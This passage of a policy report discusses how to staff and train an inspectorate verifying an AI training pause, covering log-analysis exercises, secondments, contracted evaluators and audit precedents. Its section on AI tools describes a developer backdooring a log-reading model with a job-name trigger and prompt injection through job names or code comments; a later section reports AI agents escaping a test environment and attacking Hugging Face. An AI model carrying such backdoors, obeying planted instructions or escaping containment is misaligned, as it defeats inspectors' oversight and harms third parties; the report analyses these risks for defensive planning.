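The list describes one job as a service for customers. The scheduler log shows that it held 2,048 chips for six hours, the network records show bursts every eight seconds, and the storage log shows a new 1.4-terabyte file every hour. A good candidate would recognize this as training. At 14 bytes per parameter, the files suggest a model with about 100 billion parameters. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and utilization is 40%, the job used more than the 10^22 operations at which the draft treaty requires approval:

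2,048 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 21,600 seconds ≈ 1.8 × 10^22 operations

At 20% utilization, the total would be about 9 × 10^21, just below the threshold. The best candidates would therefore report a range and ask for records that could narrow it, such as the model's configuration or how long each step took.

The examiners should also include some anomalies that have innocent explanations. For example, a brief training benchmark could appear on machines that a technician had repaired that morning. The power meter's clock could also be four minutes slow, so that a real restart seemed to have no matching drop in power. Candidates would lose marks for reporting either as a violation.

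In a second exercise, candidates would question an actor playing a polite but evasive engineer. The NRC wants resident inspectors who can handle disputes over compliance with tact, and a log test would not measure that ability.

The inspectorate should first try the test on experienced cluster engineers and on people from other technical jobs. If the two groups got similar scores, the test would be measuring something other than knowledge of clusters. Candidates could do part of the test without AI and part with an AI assistant that gives a plausible but wrong explanation of one log, because inspectors will have to notice such mistakes at work.

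### Training and qualification

The NRC trains resident inspectors in three phases, according to its *General Overview of the C-17 Resident Inspector Training and Qualification Program* (2025). The first phase takes a few weeks and covers topics such as entering a plant safely and recognizing when a worker is making an allegation. In the second, trainees spend several months learning to do basic inspections under supervision. At the end of it, they do routine inspection work while their branch chief watches and decides if they are ready for a site. In the third, they work as apprentices, doing much of the daily work themselves while a senior inspector teaches them the harder parts.

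NRC's *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025) requires staff to complete the program within 24 months. Managers should give credit for earlier experience whenever possible. The NRC has separate programs for specialties such as fire protection and cybersecurity, so it does not expect every inspector to know every specialty.

The program has few compulsory courses. Instead, a mentor watches the trainee do each task and records either "met standards" or "not ready yet". NRC's *Resident Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal and Instructions for Completion* (2025) describes the final assessment. Candidates receive realistic cases 30 to 45 days in advance and work out how to resolve them. They spend two to three hours presenting their work to a board of at least three people, most of whom are or have been qualified inspectors. The candidate's own supervisor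 cannot chair the board, and its members record their judgments separately before discussing them. Candidates who aren't ready get more practice and try again.

The IAEA relies more on an initial course. According to an older IAEA account, all new inspectors attend an introductory safeguards course that lasts ten weeks. The IAEA Bulletin (2010) described an intensive three-month course that ended in an exam, after which recruits began their first inspections. A more recent IAEA vacancy notice, *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)*, specifies a six-month training program. The training may have become longer, or the six months may include more than the introductory course.

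An AI inspectorate could combine the IAEA's course with the NRC's apprenticeship. The durations below are an illustration.

| Stage | Length | What trainees do | How they pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 3 weeks | Learn the law, site safety, confidentiality and how to receive allegations | Written exam |
| Basic course | 5 months | Study networks, meters and distributed training, and run jobs on a practice cluster | Find hidden jobs and check one hall against its register |
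| Apprenticeship | 6–12 months | Inspect real sites beside a qualified inspector | Present a prepared case to a board of three |

The full training path would take about 12 to 18 months. After the basic course, trainees could count chips and collect records under supervision, so they would be useful within six months of starting. A supercomputing engineer could skip much of the networking coursework, and a recent PhD could skip much of the material on training methods.

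Practice would be cheap. Renting 64 H100s for 100 hours would cost about $19,000, assuming a price of $3 an hour per chip. Trainees could start a training run, watch it in the network and power records, and then try to hide it from one another. But 64 chips will not reproduce the failures and delays of a cluster with thousands, so part of the course should take place at a national laboratory or a cooperative company.

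The NRC's training method depends on experienced mentors, who get time away from their normal work. A new inspectorate would have no such mentors for its first trainees, so its specialists would have to do most of the teaching, which would leave them less time for inspections. With only six specialists, an inspectorate might be able to train ten or twelve people at once, so filling 34 posts could take three rounds.

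### Testing inspectors after they qualify

Inspectors' knowledge would become outdated much faster than it does in nuclear power. The NRC (2025) requires inspectors to take refresher training to stay qualified, and it gives operations inspectors who move to a plant of a different design up to two years to complete training on that design. AI developers may change their chips, their network and how they train models within two years. Inspectors would probably need new training material at least every six months.

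Attending a course does not prove that someone would still notice a violation. Laboratories that analyze samples for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) face a more demanding proficiency test. The OPCW sends them samples that may contain traces of chemical weapons or related substances, without telling them what is there. They normally have 15 days to report what they find. A laboratory fails if it reports a relevant chemical that is not in the sample, because such a mistake could lead to a false accusation against a country.

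To stay on the OPCW's list, a laboratory must take part in a test at least once a year, and its last three grades must be at least two As and a B. Laboratories know they are being tested but don't know what the samples contain.

An AI inspectorate could do much the same with records. Twice a year, a separate team would prepare sets of logs and meter readings, some with a hidden training run and some without, and send them to every inspector. The team could use recordings from the practice cluster and from national laboratories. It would score missed runs and false alarms separately, because an inspector who flagged every set would miss no runs but raise many false alarms.

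A few tests are weak evidence of one person's ability. An inspector who finds 80% of hidden runs has a 51% chance of finding three in a row, while one who finds 95% has an 86% chance. So the inspectorate should be slow to dismiss someone over a single result. Results from all forty staff would be more informative, particularly if most of them missed the same kind of run.

If inspectors know they are being tested, the results show how well they perform when they are trying hard. To measure their ordinary attention, the inspectorate would need to hide a test in real work, for example by asking a developer to run an undeclared job. But the developer would then learn what inspectors overlook. It would be safer for the head of the inspectorate to slip altered records into an analyst's normal queue and reveal the test before any report left the inspectorate.

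### What AI tools could take over

AI tools could do much of the routine reading. They could align the timestamps in scheduler, power and storage logs, match photographs of serial numbers to the register, and list every restart that has no matching change in power. They could also point out the differences between a new version of the training code and the approved one. This might reduce the number of analysts needed and would let inspectors spend more of each visit talking to engineers. People would still have to open cabinets, judge whether an explanation was believable and take responsibility for the report.

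The best tools come from the companies the inspectorate would inspect. If an inspector used Claude to examine Anthropic's logs, Anthropic might be able to see which records had attracted attention. If the inspector used a rival's model, confidential information could end up on the rival's servers. A contract could forbid both, but the inspectorate would struggle to check whether the company complied.

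A developer could also train its model to overlook evidence against the developer. This is extreme, but testing might not rule it out. One of the Institute for Law & AI's crisis scenarios involves a backdoor, a hidden behavior that stays inactive, including during testing, until a particular signal triggers it. The signal could be a job name in a log. Even without a backdoor, an operator could write an instruction in a job name or code comment for the tool to ignore what follows. This is called prompt injection.

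Depending on one supplier also creates problems. The Energy Department's AI tools ran only on Google's Gemini when President Trump banned Anthropic's models from the government and gave agencies six months to stop using them. The ban did not affect those tools, but it led the department to add other suppliers. An inspectorate that lost its main tool during a pause would not have six months to replace it.

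The inspectorate could reduce these risks by running an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on its own computers. The records would then stay in the building, and the model would not change after testing. Open-weight models are somewhat weaker than the best commercial ones, but they may be good enough for reading logs. Because the model's developer might also be subject to inspection, the inspectorate should check important results with a second model from a different company, and should not use either model on its own developer's records.

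The tools should be evaluated with the same proficiency tests as the staff. Inspectors should also take some of those tests without AI, because people who always accept a tool's summary may lose the ability to notice when it is wrong.

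## Borrowing staff through secondments, fellowships and reserves

An inspectorate could borrow some of the people it cannot hire permanently. In a secondment, a person (the secondee) works for the inspectorate for a fixed time while keeping their job with their home employer. A fellowship is a fixed-term job, often for someone early in their career. A reserve is a list of people with other jobs who have agreed to serve when the government calls them. An engineer who would never leave a developer permanently might agree to one of these arrangements for a few weeks or a couple of years.

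The main reason to borrow staff is that their knowledge is current. A specialist who left a developer in 2026 would know that year's chips and training methods, but by 2029 might have to guess what utilization to expect. The Institute for Law & AI makes a similar case for bringing outsiders into government during an AI crisis, arguing that the people with the most current expertise usually work at the technological frontier.

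But secondees have divided interests. A secondee paid by a developer has reason to protect it, because its managers will decide on the secondee's next promotion. When inspecting a rival of that developer, the secondee has reason to learn how the rival trains its models, and may be too quick to report a violation, since a longer pause for one company helps the others. There are so few leading developers that almost every important site would belong either to the secondee's employer or to a competitor.

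### American routes for temporary staff

American agencies can take people on temporarily in several ways. Most of the details below come from the Institute for Law & AI's comparison of hiring powers. The pay for Tech Force comes from Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026), and the length of the Pentagon's exchange with private companies comes from the Department of Defense's *PPTE Information Paper* (2025).

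| Route | Who can join | Who pays | How long | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, nonprofits, research centers, and state and local governments | Agency, lender or both | Two years, extendable to four | Return to the lender |
| Expert or consultant | Anyone with the expertise | Agency, up to about $163,000 a year in 2025, unless the expert waives pay | Usually two years if full-time, no limit if occasional | Return to other work |
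| Schedule A | Depends on the category | Agency | From 60 days a year for urgent needs to four years for exchange programs | Appointment ends |
| Tech Force | Early-career technologists, and managers from partner companies | Agency, $150,000–200,000 a year for early-career staff | Up to two years | Return to industry or apply for another government job |
| Pentagon exchange | Employees of private companies | Home employer | Three months to two years, extendable to four | Return to the company |

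The agency directs the work on all these routes, but the rules restrict what a borrowed person may do.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act is probably the most useful route for an inspectorate, which could borrow supercomputing engineers from universities and evaluators from nonprofits such as METR, and share the cost with their employers. The act excludes for-profit companies, including public benefit corporations such as Anthropic. OpenAI's eligibility is unclear because it has both nonprofit and for-profit parts. The institute suggests that Congress consider admitting private companies, with safeguards, because they employ so many of the experts. But the exclusion also helps an inspectorate by keeping out people who would go straight back to a company they had inspected.

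Arranging an IPA assignment can take up to a year. An agency can certify a new lending organization only when it has a particular candidate, but the certification is permanent. An inspectorate could therefore save time in a later pause by borrowing one person early from each organization whose staff it might need.

An agency can appoint a developer's engineers as experts or consultants, but they may not do the work of its regular employees or fill in when it is short of staff. An inspectorate that already employed six frontier-scale specialists would struggle to justify appointing an expert to do the same job, though it could appoint one to advise on a training method that none of its staff knew. An expert who waives government pay may also keep their normal salary from the developer. This would cost taxpayers nothing, but the developer would be paying someone to help inspect its own industry.

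Schedule A covers jobs for which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) considers the usual competitive examination impractical. An agency could conceivably use its category for critical needs to hire someone within days or a couple of weeks, but nobody can serve under it for more than 60 days in a year. OPM can create new categories without an act of Congress, so it could create one for inspectors.

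People hired through some of these routes can also become special government employees, a legal status that loosens some conflict-of-interest rules for people the agency expects to serve no more than 130 days in a year. They may collect their usual salary from an outside employer even on days when the government also pays them. The status would suit a professor who inspected during the summer, but not a resident inspector.

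CAISI offers guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. NIST's guest researchers generally remain employed elsewhere, and the length of a visit depends on the agreement. An inspectorate could bring in a guest researcher to develop a better detector, but would probably want its own employees to exercise any legal power to enter a building.

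The inspecting agency could also hire engineers directly for a fixed term instead of borrowing them from an employer. Partnership for Public Service's *The Benefits, Challenges and Potential of Federal Public-Private Talent Exchanges* notes that agencies can already make term appointments of one to four years. An engineer would have to resign from the developer to take one. This would end the developer's control over the engineer's pay, but the engineer would have no guaranteed job to return to.

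### Tech Force's first year

Tech Force is the largest recent test of temporary technical appointments in the US government. OPM recruits and screens candidates, while agencies hire, fund and direct them. OPM wanted a first group of 1,000, possibly by the end of March 2026. Only about 60 had started by June, but about 500 had by November 17, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

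Many of the delays came from ordinary government procedures. Kupor, OPM's director, told Nextgov/FCW that personnel officials were confused about which hiring rules applied and were not used to choosing from a central list. An Energy Department official said onboarding was slow even after Tech Force had found the candidates.

Even half the target is more than twelve times the forty posts in the earlier budget, so a program like this could supply enough people. It is less certain that they would have the right skills. Applicants range from recent graduates to people with a few years' experience, and someone familiar with the program told Nextgov/FCW that they lack the experience typical of their pay grade. After training, they might do well as headquarters analysts. The managers on leave from partner companies would be closer to the specialists an inspectorate needs, but only three or four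 were joining in May.

The partner companies include OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Google's public-sector business and Nvidia, according to a list Dille published on the news site MeriTalk. An inspectorate that used these managers would borrow staff from companies it inspected and from their main chip supplier.

The Department of Justice's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026) concludes that Tech Force members on unpaid leave can generally keep shares that vest during their service. It assumes that members will take no part in any matter affecting their home company. That assumption is much less realistic for an inspector than for someone modernizing a benefits website, because a finding that one developer broke its promise could affect all its competitors. An engineer on leave from OpenAI might have to stay away from Anthropic's sites as well as OpenAI's.

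OPM does not necessarily expect members to remain in government, and the partner companies have agreed to consider them for jobs afterwards. The Institute for Law & AI's article *US Tech Force* suggests letting those who finish apply, perhaps for three years, for permanent federal posts without open competition. An inspectorate could then treat a fellowship as a long trial and keep the best people. Kupor also plans versions of Tech Force for particular departments, like the existing one for NASA, so a version for inspectors would have a precedent.

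Short periods of public service seem to attract applicants. NobleReach, a nonprofit that connects technologists with public service, had 250 applicants for 20 places in its first group and 3,000 by its third, according to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent*.

### Loans to Britain's institute and the IAEA

The AI Security Institute takes some people on secondment and warns that their benefits may differ from those of its own employees. In a British secondment, the home employer normally keeps the person on its payroll and agrees with the host department on who bears the cost. The secondee works under the department's direction and then returns to the home employer.

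Vetting need not take up much of a secondee's term. The institute requires a criminal record check and the government's baseline security check before anyone starts, and strongly prefers people who could also pass a counter-terrorism check. It may be able to accept people of any nationality. A British inspectorate with similar rules could put a secondee to work much sooner than an American one that required Top Secret clearance. But the British inspectorate would need stricter rules on conflicts of interest than the institute, because it may have to accuse companies of breaking a promise, while the institute relies on their cooperation to test their models.

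Governments also lend the IAEA "cost-free experts", whom they pay and the IAEA directs. These experts usually stay for a year or more before going home or applying for a staff post. In nuclear safeguards, they have worked largely on equipment, software, analysis and training, while the IAEA's own inspectors visit the sites. An AI inspectorate could divide the work the same way. An engineer on loan from a developer could help design a power meter or a practice exercise without seeing a competitor's secrets.

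### A reserve corps

In November 2025, the Institute for Law & AI proposed a national AI reserve corps for crises such as the theft of a leading model or an AI-assisted cyberattack. An office in one federal agency would recruit experts from companies, universities and nonprofits and obtain their security clearances in advance. Members would keep their normal jobs, train together perhaps twice a year, and serve for days or weeks as special government employees when called. While they served, the government would pay them federal rates, or more if Congress allowed it, and their employers could make up some of the difference. They would have job protections similar to those of military reservists.

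The institute considers the White House, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and NIST as possible homes for the corps. The choice could affect recruitment, because several researchers at leading AI companies said they would be less likely to join a program run by Homeland Security. NIST houses CAISI, which has relevant expertise but little experience with crises.

A reserve corps would be very useful at the start of a pause. If 30 reservists each served 20 days, they would provide 600 days of work, as much as 20 full-time inspectors would during a six-week pause. They could help with the first count of chips at many sites at once. Later, the inspectorate could recall a few of them when its own staff could not interpret a log.

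Continuous inspection would require far more reservists. The 22 site inspectors in the forty-post example would provide 4,840 days a year if each worked 220. Covering those days would take 242 reservists serving 20 days each, or 38 serving the full 130 days. Few employers would release an engineer for half of every working year. With frequent handovers, the inspectorate would also lose the knowledge an inspector gains from visiting the same building repeatedly, such as which machines often fail.

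The institute's reasoning about conflicts of interest also applies less well to inspection. The institute accepts looser rules for reservists partly because a short appointment gives them fewer chances to act on a conflict. But while a reservist's employer may have no connection to the victim of a cyberattack, a developer's employee serving as an inspector would nearly always be examining their own employer or a competitor. They could learn something valuable from a competitor's training code in an afternoon. An inspection reserve should therefore recruit mainly from universities, national laboratories and nonprofits. It could use the proficiency tests described earlier as its regular exercises.

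### Rules for people on loan

Secondees should not work on matters involving their home employer. The Pentagon already requires this of people seconded from private companies. Before starting, they must file a financial disclosure report, complete ethics training and sign a statement disqualifying them from matters related to their employer (Department of Defense, 2021). An inspectorate should extend the ban to companies in which the employer has a large stake. Google is a major investor in Anthropic, for example, so a Google engineer should inspect neither company.

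This rule still lets a developer's employee inspect competitors. The Institute for Law & AI suggests information barriers, which keep people with a conflict away from certain files and decisions. These would help, but secondees who had already seen a better training method would still remember it after returning to their employer. A developer's employees should therefore stay away from competitors' code and research interviews. They could still teach, write test cases, and estimate utilization from records with company names removed, although an experienced engineer might guess whose records they were.

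The inspectorate should also pay secondees itself. In the 1990s, the UN's first commission searching for Iraq's banned weapons depended heavily on experts whom governments lent and paid. Reports in 1999 that American intelligence had used the inspections to spy on Iraq badly damaged the commission's credibility. Its successor employed inspectors as UN staff, which couldn't guarantee their loyalty but meant that their salaries no longer came from a government with its own interest in what they found.

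A secondee's home employer keeps some influence even when the host agency pays. The Office of Evaluation Sciences, a federal research unit, explains that people on detail under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) stay on their home employer's payroll even if the agency repays the whole cost, and that the employer can still make personnel decisions that affect them. The act also allows an agency to appoint someone as a federal employee for the length of the assignment, which would be better for an inspector. But the secondee will still expect to go back, and may hesitate to upset a future manager.

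For that reason, no secondee should have sole authority over a finding, including a finding that nothing is wrong, which a lenient inspector would be most tempted to report. A permanent inspector should separately examine the same records and also sign the report.

A permanent official should also be in charge of each inspection. American rules already prevent IPA staff and outside experts from supervising federal employees. But the official has to know enough to disagree with the secondee. If the only team members with frontier-scale experience were on loan from a developer, the official would be approving conclusions that only the secondees could check. Borrowed staff can therefore supplement an inspectorate's permanent specialists but not replace them all.

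The permanent staff must also be able to continue the work if a secondee leaves suddenly. A lender can end an IPA assignment at any time, and OPM recommends 30 days' notice but does not require it. A university might need someone back to teach. A developer lending staff under a similar agreement could recall an engineer just as an inspection became awkward for the industry.

### How long a term should last

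Short terms waste a large share of a secondee's time. In this illustration, an inspectorate has 12 secondees on one-year terms, and clearance and training take up the first three months of each term. Each secondee then works for nine months, so together they provide nine working years of service:

12 × (12 − 3) ÷ 12 = 9 working years

With two-year terms, each secondee works for 21 of 24 months, so the same 12 places provide 21 working years over two years, or 10.5 a year, about 17% more.

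Three months may be too optimistic, because the basic inspection course proposed earlier takes five months even without a clearance. The advantage of two-year terms grows quickly as preparation takes longer.

| Preparation inside the term | Working years per year, one-year terms | Working years per year, two-year terms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9 | 10.5 |
| 6 months | 6 | 9 |
| 9 months | 3 | 7.5 |

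New arrivals also take up the time of permanent staff. If an inspectorate has 12 borrowed posts and teaching each arrival takes a month of a specialist's time, the teaching would take 12 months of specialist time a year under one-year terms and six under two-year terms. If each arrival also spends three months preparing, the net service each year, after subtracting teaching time, would be eight working years under one-year terms and ten under two-year terms.

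The inspectorate could recover some of the lost time by completing clearances while people are still working for their home employers. It should also stagger start dates. If all 12 secondees began one-year terms on the same day, none would be ready to inspect for the first three months of each year. If one started every month, three would always be preparing and nine inspecting.

Longer terms also have drawbacks. After two years, a secondee's knowledge of AI training methods may be almost as dated as a permanent employee's, and many employers will not want to lose a good engineer for that long. Two-year terms would therefore suit people from universities and national laboratories who inspect sites, since they need the most inspection training and their knowledge of clusters goes out of date more slowly. Developers could lend engineers for six months or a year to teach and advise, because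 these engineers would need little inspection training and their value depends on how recently they worked on a large training run.

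## Contracting the work to outside evaluators and auditors

An inspectorate could also contract out part of its work to a firm or nonprofit. A contract brings in a team with its own managers and tools, rather than one person as a secondment does. The contractor sets their pay, and civil service pay caps do not apply, as with the contractor-run laboratory described earlier. The government may limit how much of each salary it reimburses, but a fixed-price contract generally leaves the contractor free to pay more.

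Contracts also suit work that comes up only occasionally. For illustration, suppose a contractor pays a frontier-scale specialist $600,000 a year, adds 60% for overheads and profit, and sells 220 days of the specialist's time:

$600,000 × 1.6 ÷ 220 ≈ $4,400 a day

Contracting two such specialists for ten days at a site would cost about $87,000. Employing one at the same pay, plus 30% for taxes and benefits, would cost $780,000 a year. Contracting would therefore be cheaper for an inspectorate that needed a specialist for fewer than about 180 days a year.

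Contractors can pay more than a government, but they recruit from the same small group of experts. The nonprofit evaluator METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

### Who chooses the contractor, and who pays

A contractor's independence depends largely on who can hire and dismiss it. If the government chooses and pays the contractor, as it would an engineering firm, the contractor loses nothing by reporting a violation. If the government wants a violation reported, the contractor may even be too eager to find one.

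If the inspected company chooses and pays the contractor, as companies usually do with their financial auditors, a strict contractor risks losing a client. But this arrangement is quick to set up, because it needs no new law or public money.

Alternatively, every developer could pay into a common pool, and a regulator or another third party could assign the contractors and pay them from it. The industry would still bear the cost, but no developer could reward a lenient contractor or replace a strict one.

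### The embedded evaluators of autumn 2026

The AI companies' own programs mostly let the company choose its evaluators. They rely on embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access to its staff and systems. Interest in this arrangement grew after July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In September, Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" to his company. Leading AI executives then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement that includes independent evaluation but does not explain how it should work.

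Anthropic named Accenture, a large consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty will test models and their safeguards, and assess whether the models behave as their developers intend (alignment). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. The arrangement is not exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, so Accenture will also work with other developers.

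Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic's own announcement describes pooled or government funding as better. The two companies already had a partnership, announced in December 2025, and run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

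METR received broader access in October. Six of its employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The six employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, in the lowest. SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

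OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations and announced them on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The details in the table come mainly from a commentary in the newsletter thezvi, which quotes the terms.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Scale and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own safety controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
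| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run at first, with a second assessment still under discussion |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's team will look for evidence in OpenAI's training, evaluations and internal use of its models, and in the models' recorded reasoning, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo can read relevant code and training data and send questions to intermediate versions of a model. However, OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI has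 agreed not to withhold something merely because it looks bad.

Critics say this is far less access than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to meet other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also noted that no standards for this kind of work exist yet.

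The approved list matters because employees often know which questions outsiders have failed to ask. Weeks before the announcement, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for what it described as mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which republished a CNBC report. OpenAI disputed this. Whatever the reason, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

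### What evaluators may publish

Evaluators and companies have argued most about publication. In early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters in a story carried by The Indian Express. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, while Anthropic could comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, but would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose major redactions.

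OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators make them public, which is one of the seven principles for outside assessors described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less sense for a violation of a training pause, because the training run could finish before the public found out.

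METR's first report under its new access to Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are but still have to trust its judgment.

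Confidentiality would probably be a bigger problem for private evaluators if they were checking a pause. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material. An inspector would use this information to show that a training run had exceeded its limit. A public inspectorate could show it in confidence to a court or another government, but a private evaluator allowed to publish only its conclusion has no such body to show it to.

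Evaluators also restrain themselves in what they publish. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack together and stood by their findings. But they acknowledged that their report might deter developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this risk influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted it. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this, because access would not depend on an invitation.

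### How independent the evaluators are

On September 18, more than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter setting out minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. According to the Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter says that AI developers should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on what the evaluators find. The letter, which later had more than 200 signatures, also asks for broad access and protection from retaliation.

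Accenture appears to fall short of these conditions because of its joint business group with Anthropic. Accenture is large and has many other clients, so it might easily survive losing Anthropic's fees, but its managers could still worry that a harsh report would damage the rest of the relationship. Goodfire's position is also uncomfortable. The newsletter thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The newsletter also compares Goodfire's current work to an ordinary supplier's.

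METR is more financially independent. It says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and Anthropic said METR would fund the work the two were discussing. Critics, including former White House adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR also needs the companies' permission to enter, which they can withdraw.

AI developers worry that outside evaluators could leak their secrets to competitors. They have discussed having their employees observe evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Such a ban would protect trade secrets, but it would also tie up most of the few qualified organizations. If six organizations could do the work and five developers each needed one, only one would be left to check the others' results. Evaluators working at only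 one developer would also find it harder to notice when its explanation for an odd log would make no sense at any other company.

### Why these teams cannot yet verify a pause

None of these programs was set up to verify a pause. The evaluators examine what models do and whether safety tests would catch bad behavior, while an inspector checking a pause has to determine what the chips are doing. The inspector would have to look for undisclosed runs, whereas even METR's assessment of a reinforcement learning run starts with a run OpenAI selected.

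Evaluators and inspectors need some of the same skills. People who have studied the checkpoints and records of a large reinforcement learning run would be better at recognizing another. Anthropic also says embedded evaluators can verify that it keeps its safety commitments, so it could ask METR's six staff to confirm its six-week training delay. With employee-like access, they might well notice a large new project. But to confirm that no run was under way, they would probably need more technical information, including the model architecture, which Anthropic currently keeps from them. Without knowing the architecture, they would find it hard to judge training code or estimate a run's computation.

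Outside evaluators would also need more time. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack began as a two-day visit and grew to six days over three visits. The investigators received a more complete set of records only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. The three investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of them later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or missing important details.

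### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran with the state's pollution regulator, covering 473 industrial plants. The state required these plants to have private firms audit their pollution, and the plants normally chose and paid their own auditors.

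Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, while independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. The auditors missed nearly nine violations in ten, and many of their readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

The researchers randomly selected 233 of the plants for a different system. They assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then back-checked the auditors' work by repeating a random 20% of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

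Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn about violations. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the old system failed because of its incentives and not because honest or competent auditors were scarce. But the researchers changed several rules together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed.

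A pooled fund for AI inspection could copy all of these rules. The back-checks would be especially valuable because a small number can deter a lot of cheating. If an inspectorate randomly repeated 20% of a contractor's checks, five false reports would give it a 67% chance of selecting at least one:

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67

Inspectors who back-check a contractor's work can usually measure a factory's smoke again a week later, but an AI training run may be over by then. The contractor would therefore have to preserve the original meter readings and copies of the logs for them to examine. The draft treaty would require those copies to stay at the site, so the back-checkers would have to go there.

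Random assignment would also be harder in AI. Gujarat had many audit firms and hundreds of plants, whereas AI would have only a handful of evaluators and developers. A developer could often guess which evaluator was coming next, and an evaluator would know it would soon return to the same developer. Central payment and back-checks would still work with such small numbers, so they are probably the parts most worth copying.

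### Aviation's warning about delegation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft as safe, has long delegated much of the detailed work to manufacturers. At Boeing, the company's own employees checked designs on the FAA's behalf. The arrangement let the regulator use expertise it could not afford to employ, and for many years it coincided with a very good safety record.

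Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. In its 2020 report on the aircraft, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that excessive delegation had weakened the FAA's oversight. Boeing had about 1,500 people doing delegated work, while the FAA office that supervised them had about 45.

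The committee also found that the delegates were under pressure. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents reported possible undue pressure. At least four delegates knew, but did not tell the FAA, that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated failure of the software, with results he considered catastrophic.

These delegates were Boeing's own employees, so an outside evaluator should be more independent. But if a government relied entirely on outside evaluators, its officials could end up approving conclusions they could not check, as with secondees. The FAA had this weakness too, even though it employed its own engineers.

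### What audit laws can provide

Legislation can require AI companies to admit auditors, so that access no longer depends on the company's invitation. Illinois's SB 315 deals with audits of AI developers by outside firms. An audit requirement is not enough by itself, since the plants in Gujarat were subject to one too. A law meant to help check a pause should also specify who assigns the auditor and whether the audit covers computing records as well as written safety policies.

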